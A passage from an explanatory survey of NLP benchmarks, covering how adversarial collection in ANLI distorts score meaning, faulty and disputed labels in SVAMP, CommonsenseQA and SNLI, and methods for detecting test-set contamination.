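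The categories are also rather rough. A second expert relabelled 300 of the items and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about the broad categories. If a category applies to 30% of items, two people assigning it at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²).

The finer categories reveal more about what the models lacked. Some kinds of inference remained hard even though they were common in the data, so the models had probably seen many examples in training. These involved outside facts, working out which words refer to the same thing, negation, and changes in sentence structure (such as the difference between "Bill bit John" and "John bit Bill"). The models also struggled with several rarer kinds, including counting, ages, idioms and the assumption that a list is complete.

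### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ANLI stayed difficult for several years. Williams and colleagues noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made almost no progress on it in 2020, and that DeBERTa, a strong fine-tuned model from 2021, scored below 70%. In 2024, none of the Llama and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored above 70% on round 3.

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Boundary on Natural Language Inference*, tested three Qwen2.5 models, which had to write out their reasoning before giving a label. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote several responses to the same item, and training made the responses with the right label more likely. The training items were round 3 items that the 7-billion-parameter model had missed. The table also repeats RoBERTa's 2019 result.

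| Model | Parameters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, all data (2019) | 0.36 billion | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 72.9% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained further | 7.6 billion | 76.5% | 64.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, compressed | 14.8 billion | 73.2% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, compressed, trained further | 14.8 billion | 78.3% | 66.9% | 62.2% |
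| Qwen2.5-32B, compressed | 32.8 billion | 79.8% | 70.8% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, compressed, trained further | 32.8 billion | 83.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The two larger models ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in about four bits. Compression lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by between 4.5 and 5.5 points on each round before further training. This may explain why the 14-billion-parameter model is hardly better than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model.

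Before its further training, Qwen2.5-7B was about level with RoBERTa on round 1 but 14 points ahead on each of the later rounds. RoBERTa's low scores on those rounds must partly reflect weaknesses specific to it that the item writers had found. But the Qwen models also did worse with each round, although nobody wrote the items to fool them. The later rounds therefore seem harder in general, whether because they need more difficult inferences or because their labels are less certain.

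The gain from further training is easier to interpret for the largest model, because Miralles-González and colleagues compared its round 3 answers before and after the training. The answers differed on 209 of the 1,200 test items. On these, the trained model got 81 more entailment items right than before, 12 fewer neutral items, and the same number of contradictions. The most common change was from neutral to entailment. The model may have become better at recognizing entailment, or it may have learned how much certainty ANLI's writers and verifiers required before they called a hypothesis "definitely correct". Learning that threshold would raise the score without improving the model's inferences.

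The most recent scores for small models come from Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They tested six models on round 3 by prompting alone, first without solved examples and then with examples of various lengths. They report macro-F1, which balances missed items against false alarms for each label and averages the three scores. Macro-F1 differs from accuracy, though the two are often close when the labels are balanced.

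| Model | Parameters | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 billion | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30 billion | 60.5 | 64.1 |

The last column somewhat overstates performance because it gives each model's best result from several settings. The best number of examples varied widely, from one for Phi-4-mini to 55 for Gemma 3 4B.

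Size matters more on ANLI than on SVAMP. Without examples in the prompt, the three smallest models score 13 to 16 points below the larger ones, and only a few points above the 42.8% accuracy that RoBERTa reached in 2019 without the context. A score in the high forties on round 3 is therefore weak evidence of inference, since a model can get close to it from the hypotheses alone. The small models may still use the context, because they had only the prompt, whereas RoBERTa had trained on ANLI and could learn its patterns.

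## How adversarial construction changes what a score means

ANLI's test set includes only items that a model answered incorrectly during collection, which is not true of the other three benchmarks. 50% accuracy on ANLI therefore means something different from 50% on the others, even after correcting for guessing.

### Four ways to make a test

Patel and colleagues had studied how models failed before they wrote SVAMP, so they had a good idea of which changes would cause trouble. But they didn't select problems based on a model's answers, so Graph2Tree could have scored anything from 0% to 100%, and its 43.8% was a finding about the model.

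CommonsenseQA is hard because its distractors fit the topic of the question, and no model's answers affected which questions were kept. SNLI was not designed to be difficult.

| Dataset | Source of difficulty | Did a model's answers decide which items stayed? | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Small changes to familiar problems | No | The model misreads the changed problems |
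| CommonsenseQA | Distractors related to the question | No | It can't tell related concepts apart |
| SNLI | None intended | No | It can't judge simple captions |
| ANLI | Hypotheses that fooled the adversary model | Yes | It shares the adversary's weaknesses, or the items are hard for most models |

### From 91% to zero

The selection effect in ANLI is easy to state formally. Let h be the adversary model, g the model under test, x an item and y its correct label. The test set contains x only if h got it wrong, so g's accuracy estimates

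P(g(x) = y | h(x) ≠ y)

and not P(g(x) = y), its accuracy on everything the writers produced. If g is the adversary itself, the result is zero however good the model is. An adversary that failed on 1% of the hypotheses would score 0%, and so would one that failed on 99%.

In round 1 of ANLI, the adversary was a BERT-large model that scored 91.3% on SNLI. Its labels matched the writers' on 70.32% of the hypotheses they wrote to fool it, a drop that reflects their efforts and ANLI's longer contexts. The further drop to 0% on the round 1 test set is due entirely to selection, because that set includes only hypotheses the model labelled incorrectly.

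(Agreement with the writer isn't quite the same as accuracy, because writers sometimes chose the wrong label.)

In round 3, the RoBERTa adversaries agreed with the writers on about 83% of the hypotheses, an error rate of 17.47%. Yet RoBERTa's test score was 20.4%, and it was above zero only because there were several adversaries. The adversaries had become harder to fool since round 1, but this isn't visible in their test scores. Nie and colleagues recommend judging an adversary by its error rate, as long as the writers are equally skilled and the contexts equally difficult. The new kinds of text in round 3, for example, raised the error rate slightly.

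For other models, the test score leaves out a large part of the picture. Suppose the adversary was wrong on a share e of all the hypotheses, and that another model scores s on the test set. That model's accuracy on all the hypotheses would be

A = (1 − e)r + es,

where r is its accuracy on the hypotheses the adversary got right. The test set contains none of those, so it can't measure r.

A RoBERTa model trained on the same SNLI and MultiNLI data as BERT-large scored 47.6% on the round 1 test set. If we count every disagreement between BERT-large and the writer as an error, BERT-large's error rate e is 0.2968. RoBERTa's accuracy on all the round 1 hypotheses then depends on r, its accuracy on those BERT-large labelled correctly, and could be from 14% (if r is 0) to 84% (if r is 1). It was probably nearer 84%, because RoBERTa also beat BERT-large on SNLI and MultiNLI. But even at 84%, it would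 lead BERT-large by only 14 points, compared with 47.6 on the test set.

On the later rounds, where the adversaries were RoBERTa models, the ranking of the same two models reversed. BERT-large scored 28.9% against RoBERTa's 25.4% on round 2, and 28.8% against 22.1% on round 3. Only the round 3 gap exceeds sampling noise.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

The safest use of an ANLI score is to compare two models on the same round, under the same conditions, when neither is related to that round's adversary. Comparing a trained model with a hypothesis-only model trained on the same data is also reasonable. A comparison with RoBERTa's 2019 results on rounds 2 and 3 overstates the newer model's advantage. Comparing a model's scores on different rounds is also risky, because both the adversaries and the texts changed.

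ANLI's hypotheses were chosen because they fooled a model, so an ANLI score doesn't estimate how often a model will misjudge ordinary text. ANLI also has longer passages and different subjects than SNLI, so the gap between a model's scores on the two doesn't measure a single weakness. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a system that breaks texts into small statements and connects them in a graph. This representation lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 on ANLI. Each figure is informative because it comes from a comparison within one dataset, but the larger drop on ANLI is harder to explain because the datasets differ in several ways.

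### Is the test unfair to the adversary?

ANLI's results suggest that an adversary's relatives suffer along with it, but three rounds are too few to establish a pattern. Automatic filtering makes larger experiments possible because nobody has to write new items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used an algorithm called AFLite, which removes the easy items from an existing dataset. Their version has four steps:

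1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data, and use it to convert each item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the converted training items.
3. Remove the items that a large share of these classifiers label correctly, from both the training and the evaluation data.
4. Repeat until a pass removes few training items.

Phang and colleagues filtered the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense tests, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the items that remained.

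Stronger adversaries generally left items that were harder for every model, but the models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary. Almost every model fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model as it did, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

Some of the reordering may be noise. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. When scores are that close together and near chance, a few items can move a model several places. But noise doesn't explain why models so consistently fell in the rankings when the data was filtered against them. Filtering with stronger adversaries also left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended more on debatable labels.

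Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI after training them on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored about chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance. This resembles the filtering results, but they drew no firm conclusion about ANLI because it had only two kinds of adversary. Neither was among the strongest models in the filtering experiments, where filtering with the strongest models had distorted the rankings most. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's score.

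Using a panel of adversaries reduces each model's influence on the test but doesn't make the test neutral. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains this with a rule that keeps an item if fewer than half of four models solve it. Suppose exactly one of the other three models solves an item. The rule then removes the item if the fourth model also solves it and keeps it if the fourth model fails. Whenever a model's answer affects the outcome, it either removes an item the model got right or keeps one it got wrong. Taking part can therefore never help a model's score, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

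Li found that on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty persisted when the models answered in another prompt format. When one family of models held half of the votes, its non-voting members were also at a small disadvantage. The effect on rankings may still be limited. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-question benchmark MMLU, kept some of the original questions. On those questions, the unexpected changes in order mostly involved models that scored near chance or descended from Llama 2. Li established no reversal among the filter models and the systems not derived from them.

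The panels in ANLI's later rounds offered little variety, because they consisted only of RoBERTa models.

Filtering against one model may not remove a shortcut for the next. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same items correctly under the same condition. Similarly, ANLI's writers avoided SNLI's shortcuts but introduced new ones.

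### How an opponent changes what people write

People who earn a bonus for fooling a model have a reason to avoid topics it handles well. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to three groups. The first tried to fool BERT, the second another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups saw the same short Wikipedia passages. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

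Of 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In a matched set of the same size that BERT answered wrongly, the counts were 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, and workers who noticed this wrote other kinds of questions. A few wrote questions that nobody would normally ask, such as which number in the passage was one digit less than the largest. Reviewers discarded most of these, but some stayed in the data.

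Because the writers were assigned to groups at random, the differences between the groups must come from the presence of the model. These differences support the worry that adversarial tests end up with unusual items, though the effect depends on which model the writers are trying to fool. In samples of 100 questions, the BERT group wrote more numerical questions than the group without a model, but the ELECTRA group did not.

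The study's main result is that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets than models trained on ordinary questions, but usually did worse on 12 datasets from other sources. On questions that other workers had written to fool a RoBERTa model, RoBERTa scored 9.1 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. Training on ordinary questions gave BERT a significant advantage on nine of the 12 datasets, and the gain was more than ten points on six of those.

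If training can improve a model's performance on adversarial questions and worsen it on most others, a higher score on an adversarial test is weak evidence of general improvement. In the experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, one of the other tests on which performance did not worsen was DROP, a reading test that is itself adversarial. They did not test whether adversarial test sets rank models wrongly.

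Adversarial training data can also remain useful after its adversary is out of date. *Beat the AI* (2020) collected reading-comprehension questions against three models of increasing strength. On questions it had previously missed, RoBERTa scored 39.9 points on a measure of word overlap after training on data collected against BiDAF, a much weaker model, and 41.0 after training on data collected against RoBERTa itself. This doesn't show that an old adversarial test set remains a good test.

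### The argument over adversarial benchmarks

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that ordinary benchmarks have become too easy and contain too many shortcuts, but they don't think adversarial test sets are the solution. They point out that anyone can make a model look bad by testing it only on examples it gets wrong.

They worry mainly that such a test favors models that differ from the adversary, whether or not they are better. A developer might avoid all the data used to pretrain the adversary, hoping the new model would make different mistakes. In the notation above, this could raise P(g(x) = y | h(x) ≠ y) without raising P(g(x) = y), because the new mistakes would mostly be on items the adversary got right, which the test set excludes.

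For the same reason, the test may leave out skills that the adversary model already had, so a new model could lack those skills without scoring any lower.

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve conventional benchmarks. They want tests that cover the full range of language a task involves, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect small improvements, and don't reward harmful social biases. Even on optimistic assumptions, they estimate that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They do see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people look for errors in each of several systems and the organizers compare how hard it was to find valid ones. Every system then faces items aimed at its own weaknesses, so no system is at a disadvantage from being the only one targeted.

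Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on ANLI, defend the adversarial approach in *Dynabench*. They describe an online platform where people write examples that current models get wrong, which researchers then use to test and train better models. They argue that a model's worst cases matter more than its average performance if people are going to rely on it. They also propose measuring a model's quality by how often people can fool it, which avoids the problem that a model scores zero by design on examples selected because they fooled it.

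Kiela and colleagues accept many of the objections. They agree that adversarial writing may produce unnatural text, and recommend combining it with ordinary data. They suggest using several model architectures so that writers don't concentrate on one model's quirks, and had begun a fourth round of NLI collection using two. They also recommend testing models on all earlier rounds and on any good conventional test set, to check that a model that improves on the latest round hasn't become worse at what it could do before.

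That last recommendation answers much of Bowman and Dahl's criticism, because a conventional test covers the items an adversarial one leaves out. It also means an adversarial score is incomplete without a conventional one. Papers that report only ANLI's third round don't follow it.

Kiela and colleagues estimate that an ANLI item costs about $1.00, compared with about $0.50 for a validated SNLI item. They hope adversarial benchmarks will last long enough to justify the extra cost. They admit that no one can use future models as adversaries, but they expect a varied group of good current models to be a reasonable substitute, though they don't guarantee it.

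### Collecting new rounds

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were near the highest yet achieved and too close together to tell the models apart reliably. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test data private made little difference.

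An adversarial benchmark also becomes less adversarial as new models become less like the ones used to build it. As models become less like RoBERTa, ANLI becomes more of an ordinary collection of hard items. If a new model's errors were independent of RoBERTa's, its score on ANLI's third round would estimate its accuracy on all the hypotheses written for that round. Real models' errors are unlikely to be that independent, because some items are difficult for most models and some labels are doubtful.

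The obvious remedy is to collect new rounds of examples against new models. *Dynatask* (2022) describes an extension of Dynabench that lets other researchers set up their own tasks and revise a benchmark when it becomes too easy for current models.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines how much repeated data collection can improve models. In each round of its main setup, researchers train a classifier with an error of at most ε on the current data, people find the cases it gets wrong, and those cases join the data for the next round. After the last round, a vote among the classifiers decides the final predictions.

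If training were perfect, each classifier would correctly classify every case its predecessors got wrong. No two classifiers would share a mistake, so a majority vote of three would always be right. With imperfect training, some mistakes overlap, but three rounds can still reduce the error from ε to the order of ε² (from 10% to the order of 1%, for example), provided the starting data are similar enough to the full range of cases.

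Further rounds don't guarantee more progress. As the data accumulate, each old group of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture, so a new classifier can fail on it again while keeping its total error below ε. Shirali and colleagues proved that in the worst case the error stays at or above ε²/8, however many rounds there are. If randomly labeled examples make up more than ε of the data, the process also keeps collecting them, because no classifier can learn them, and they become a substantial part of the collection.

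A more complicated design combines the results of three groups of three rounds and can reduce the error to the order of ε³. It needs nine rounds of collection, three times as many as ANLI had.

The lower limit is a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the basic process on SNLI 50 times. They gave extra weight to existing pairs that a model got wrong instead of having people write new ones. The error levelled off above zero, even though they kept only pairs that an earlier model had labelled correctly.

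An experiment with human writers was more encouraging. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on ten passages. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses.

Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting training data using a test set that experts had written without a model. Ordinary data gave the best results after the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues may therefore have seen little benefit partly because they collected only one round. But Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because performance was levelling off,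 so their result doesn't show that progress would continue. They also used the same ten passages for training and testing, so it doesn't show that the gains would carry over to new texts.

Recent projects have tried to reduce the need for human writers. *VAULT* (2025) proposes using a language model to generate adversarial updates for NLI. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) describes an automated system that revises its tasks over several rounds to make them harder while preserving the differences between models' scores. By the fourth round, the system had produced three scenarios that Claude Sonnet 5 solved perfectly and GPT-5.4 failed completely. Progress then stalled for three rounds, partly because some revisions made tasks easier by asking a model to confirm logic it had already mastered. The system dropped scenarios that didn't become harder after two attempts.

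Choosing tasks because two models score differently on them creates a problem similar to ANLI's. The gap between the models' scores is then partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, so a fair comparison would need new tasks that played no part in that choice.

*Agent Island* (2026) instead has models compete in games with several players. New opponents create new situations, so the test can become harder as models improve. A statistical model estimates each player's strength from the order in which the players finish. These ratings are relative, so they can show that one model plays better than another but not what share of a fixed set of problems either can solve.

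## Wrong labels, human disagreement and leaked test items

Doubtful labels are a problem for other benchmarks as well as ANLI. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the recorded one, so it is misleading if the recorded answers are wrong or if the model saw them during training.

### How faulty items limit a score

An item is faulty if its recorded answer is wrong or if it has no clear answer. Suppose that a share q of a benchmark's items are faulty. If a model solves a share a of the sound items and matches the recorded answer on a share m of the faulty ones, its accuracy is

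A = (1 − q)a + qm.

A model that solved every sound item would score 1 − q(1 − m), where q is the share of items that are faulty and m is the share of those faulty items on which the model matches the labelled answer. If q is 10% and m is 50%, the score is 95%. The model could score higher only by matching more of the faulty answers, which wouldn't mean that it reasoned better.

### Faulty problems in SVAMP

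Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 SVAMP questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 27 questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly posed, and corrected the recorded answers to three more. In one of the 300 questions, 14 bags hold equal numbers of cookies, there are 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the task is to find the number of bags of cookies. The recorded answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag, but the right answer is 14.

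The 24 models tested made an average of 18.8 errors on the original 300 questions and 4.3 on the 273 that remained after cleaning. Average accuracy therefore rose from 93.7% to 98.4%, and about three quarters of the apparent errors came from flaws in the benchmark. The drop of 14.5 errors also implies that the models matched the recorded answer on roughly half of the 30 faulty questions.

| Model | Errors on the 273 cleaned questions | Error rate |
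|---|---|---|
| o1 (high effort) | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini Thinking | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 2.9% |
| Mistral Small | 11 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13 | 4.8% |

Errors caused by faulty items in the original questions would have hidden most of these differences. Even a perfect score on 273 questions leaves some doubt, because a model with a true error rate of 1% would get one about 6% of the time.

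Faulty items explain a smaller share of small models' errors. Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B missed 17.3% of SVAMP's problems. Even if a tenth of the problems were faulty and the model missed all of those, it would still have missed at least 7% of SVAMP's problems through its own mistakes.

Vendrow and colleagues give only a lower bound on the number of faults, because they didn't inspect questions where every model's answer matched the recorded answer. They therefore missed faults where all the models read an ambiguous question the way its writer did, or made the same mistake as the writer.

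Strohmaier and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen SVAMP problems themselves, without relying on models to find faults. They found nine that made no sense and another 17 that were solvable but unrealistic. Nine in 100 is close to the 30 in 300 that Vendrow and colleagues found, but the two groups applied different standards. On GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found fault with 27 of 300 questions, while Strohmaier and colleagues called none of their 100 nonsensical.

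Researchers who use a cleaned version of one benchmark may still use the original version of SVAMP. For example, *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) reports results on GSM8K-Platinum, which keeps 1,209 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, but uses SVAMP's original 300-problem test set.

Researchers can also find suspicious answers without reading every item. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the recorded answer. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items that showed the opposite pattern, using the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, none of them among the four discussed here. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, according to reference judgments that came mostly from other strong models. The method has a similar limitation, however, because items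 on which all the generative models gave the same answer can't show whether stronger models do better. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 such items.

### How far people agree about common sense

A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is usually easy to recognize, but people can disagree about which of the five options in a CommonsenseQA question is best. The lenient check that Talmor and colleagues used probably left some doubtful answers in the dataset.

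Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, examined 125 of the validation questions. They showed people a question with only one of its answer options and asked them to rate how plausible that answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, and nobody rated two options for the same question. On 28 questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the one labelled correct.

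That doesn't mean 22.4% of the recorded answers are wrong. With five ratings per option, some of the mismatches must be noise. People rating options separately also can't apply the convention that the most specific answer is correct, as in the question about the toy car. When Palta and colleagues showed other people all five options together, the majority chose the recorded answer on just over 87% of the questions.

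But Palta and colleagues inspected the 28 questions and found that most were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Few of the 28 other questions they inspected for comparison had such problems.

They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.64 when people rated each option separately and 0.71 when they chose among all five. People agreed less when the two best options had similar ratings. The second-best option had an average rating of 3.23, slightly above "plausible", so a typical CommonsenseQA question has at least one wrong answer that people find acceptable on its own. All the raters were in the United States, and agreement might well be lower in a more varied group.

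The next table shows how often models and people chose the recorded answer. A question is "disputed" if another option had the highest plausibility rating.

| | Disputed questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 55.6% | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.3% | 76.1% | 72.2% |
| Yi 6B | 63.0% | 84.1% | 79.1% |
| Yi 9B | 74.1% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
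| People (majority) | 70.4% | 92.6% | 87.4% |

GPT-4 leads Yi 9B by less than two points across all questions, but by almost seven on the undisputed ones. The disputed questions may therefore make a small model look closer to a large one than it is, although there are fewer than 30 of them, so a handful of answers could change this result.

A model that scores 91%, among the highest scores of 2026, matches the recorded answers more often than the majority of a new group of people did. It may know more than they do, or it may have learned the habits of CommonsenseQA's writers.

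### When people disagree about an inference

SNLI's development pairs, which e-SNLI also uses, have five labels each, and the majority label counts as correct. Five people are too few to show whether a dissenting label is a slip or a view that many readers share. Nie, Zhou and Bansal therefore collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items to build ChaosNLI, which they describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020). Of these items, 3,113 come from SNLI and MultiNLI. They were chosen because only three of their five original labels agreed, so they show more disagreement than a random sample would.

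In one MultiNLI item, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. Of 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. Readers can reasonably take "sorry" as an apology, which makes the hypothesis a contradiction, or as a figure of speech, which makes it an entailment. The original label was contradiction, so a model that answered entailment, the most common choice, would be marked wrong.

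In ChaosNLI, collecting 100 labels per item changes the majority label for 25% of the SNLI items. That is nearly 400 pairs, or about 4% of SNLI's development set. A larger group would have labeled these pairs differently, but the original labels aren't necessarily errors.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to separate errors from genuine disagreement. Annotators first label a pair and write an explanation for each label they choose. Later they judge whether each explanation, including their own, makes sense. In one example, two people had chosen neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Only the two who chose neutral still accepted their own explanations, so entailment and contradiction counted as errors, even though the contradiction explanation convinced everyone except its writer. The method is slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for 500 pairs.

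More precise language doesn't remove the disagreement. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues wrote premise-hypothesis pairs based on category theory papers. One premise states that certain axioms "resemble" those of a known structure, and the hypothesis states that they are the axioms of that structure. Some people would call this an entailment and others a contradiction, because "resemble" can suggest that two things are not the same. On a separate set of 89 pairs written by GPT-4, mathematicians agreed with one another on 80.

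ChaosNLI has no ANLI items, but an expert who categorized ANLI's development items for Williams and colleagues disagreed with the label on 3.3% of items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. In one item she disagreed with, the context explains how to limbo with a long pole, and the hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance. The label is neutral, although most people know that limbo is a dance. She marked other items as ambiguous, such as one about whether a film from 2012 is seven years old "this year".

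These are low rates for a dataset of this kind. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of the items they sampled from four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source, a task close to NLI. ANLI's verification step probably removed many mistakes. The models of 2024 got 30% or more of round 3 wrong, and if the expert's figures are right, wrong labels explain only a small part of that. But the figures are based on one person's opinion, and another expert might have disagreed with different labels.

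### Comparing models with a hundred people

Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to find out how much the choice of label affects a model's score. They scored their six base models against both the original labels and the majority label among the 100 new ones for each item.

| Model | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, new majority | MultiNLI, original labels | MultiNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
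| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 51.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1% | 64.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

The new labels helped the three largest models most, mainly on MultiNLI, while the two smallest gained little or nothing. Ambiguity explains more of the largest model's errors. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one.

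The larger models in each family clearly outscored the smaller ones on ANLI's third round. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The larger model's ANLI score began to improve after 250 billion tokens and passed that of a fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller model's score improved much more slowly.

Changing the labels still leaves one correct answer per item. Madaan and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities a model gave to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

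JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose that two imaginary models label the pair about being sorry:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | JSD from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 12% | 40% | – |
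| Model A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Model B | 40% | 15% | 45% | 0.005 |

Model A is right and model B is wrong according to the majority label. But model B's probabilities are much closer to the human distribution, while model A assigns almost no probability to a reading that 40 people chose.

All six models were closer to people than random distributions were, and larger models were closer than smaller ones, but they were all still much further from people than two groups of people were from each other. A low divergence is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a model detects both readings. A model may also spread its probability because it can't determine which label is right, and the result can look the same as if it had captured human disagreement.

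Researchers still use ChaosNLI for such comparisons. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses its 100 labels per item as the human reference for panels of language-model judges.

### How to detect leaked items

Contamination means that test items were in a model's training data. The usual check is to search the data for matching text. Madaan and colleagues looked for 8-grams, which are sequences of eight tokens, and gave each test item a score equal to the percentage of its tokens that were part of a sequence also found in the training data. They then chose a threshold, called every item above it contaminated, and calculated

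estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on uncontaminated items.

If the model had benefited from leaked items, the gain should be positive. The test requires access to the training data, so they repeated it with many thresholds for the two models they had trained themselves.

Large parts of SNLI counted as contaminated at low thresholds, but the estimated gain was almost zero. Madaan and colleagues suspect that most matches came from the premises, because the photo captions were already public. Training on a caption doesn't give a model the label for a hypothesis that someone wrote later. Almost every ANLI item also contained at least one match, probably because its contexts come from published texts. The estimated gain on ANLI jumped at the lowest threshold, but so few items remained in the uncontaminated group that Madaan and colleagues attribute the jump to chance.

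For small models, the SNLI result is weak evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model never scored above chance on SNLI during training, so any leaked items did not help it, but it might have shown no benefit even if its training data contained them. Models from other developers have different training data, and a search for exact matches would miss paraphrased items.

### Fresh test sets

Anyone can test for leakage without seeing the training data by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much worse on the new questions, it may have seen the old ones. Strohmaier and colleagues did this with 20 problems from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds. They wrote a new version of each problem with the same mathematics in a different setting, and o3 solved both versions of every problem every time.

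GSM1k is a larger example. According to *Math*, a page from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, GSM1k imitates GSM8K because many people suspected that GSM8K had leaked. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are hard to tell apart, so GSM1k's creators showed people four questions from GSM8K and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would have given 20%.

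Some models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the strongest models and many weaker ones did about equally well on both. A low score alone therefore doesn't suggest that a model relied on leaked questions. The models that did worse on GSM1k still solved many of its questions, so they had learned more than a list of answers. GSM1k's creators also doubted that leaked questions fully explained the gaps. A developer can tailor a model to a benchmark without training on its test items, for example by choosing the version that scores highest.

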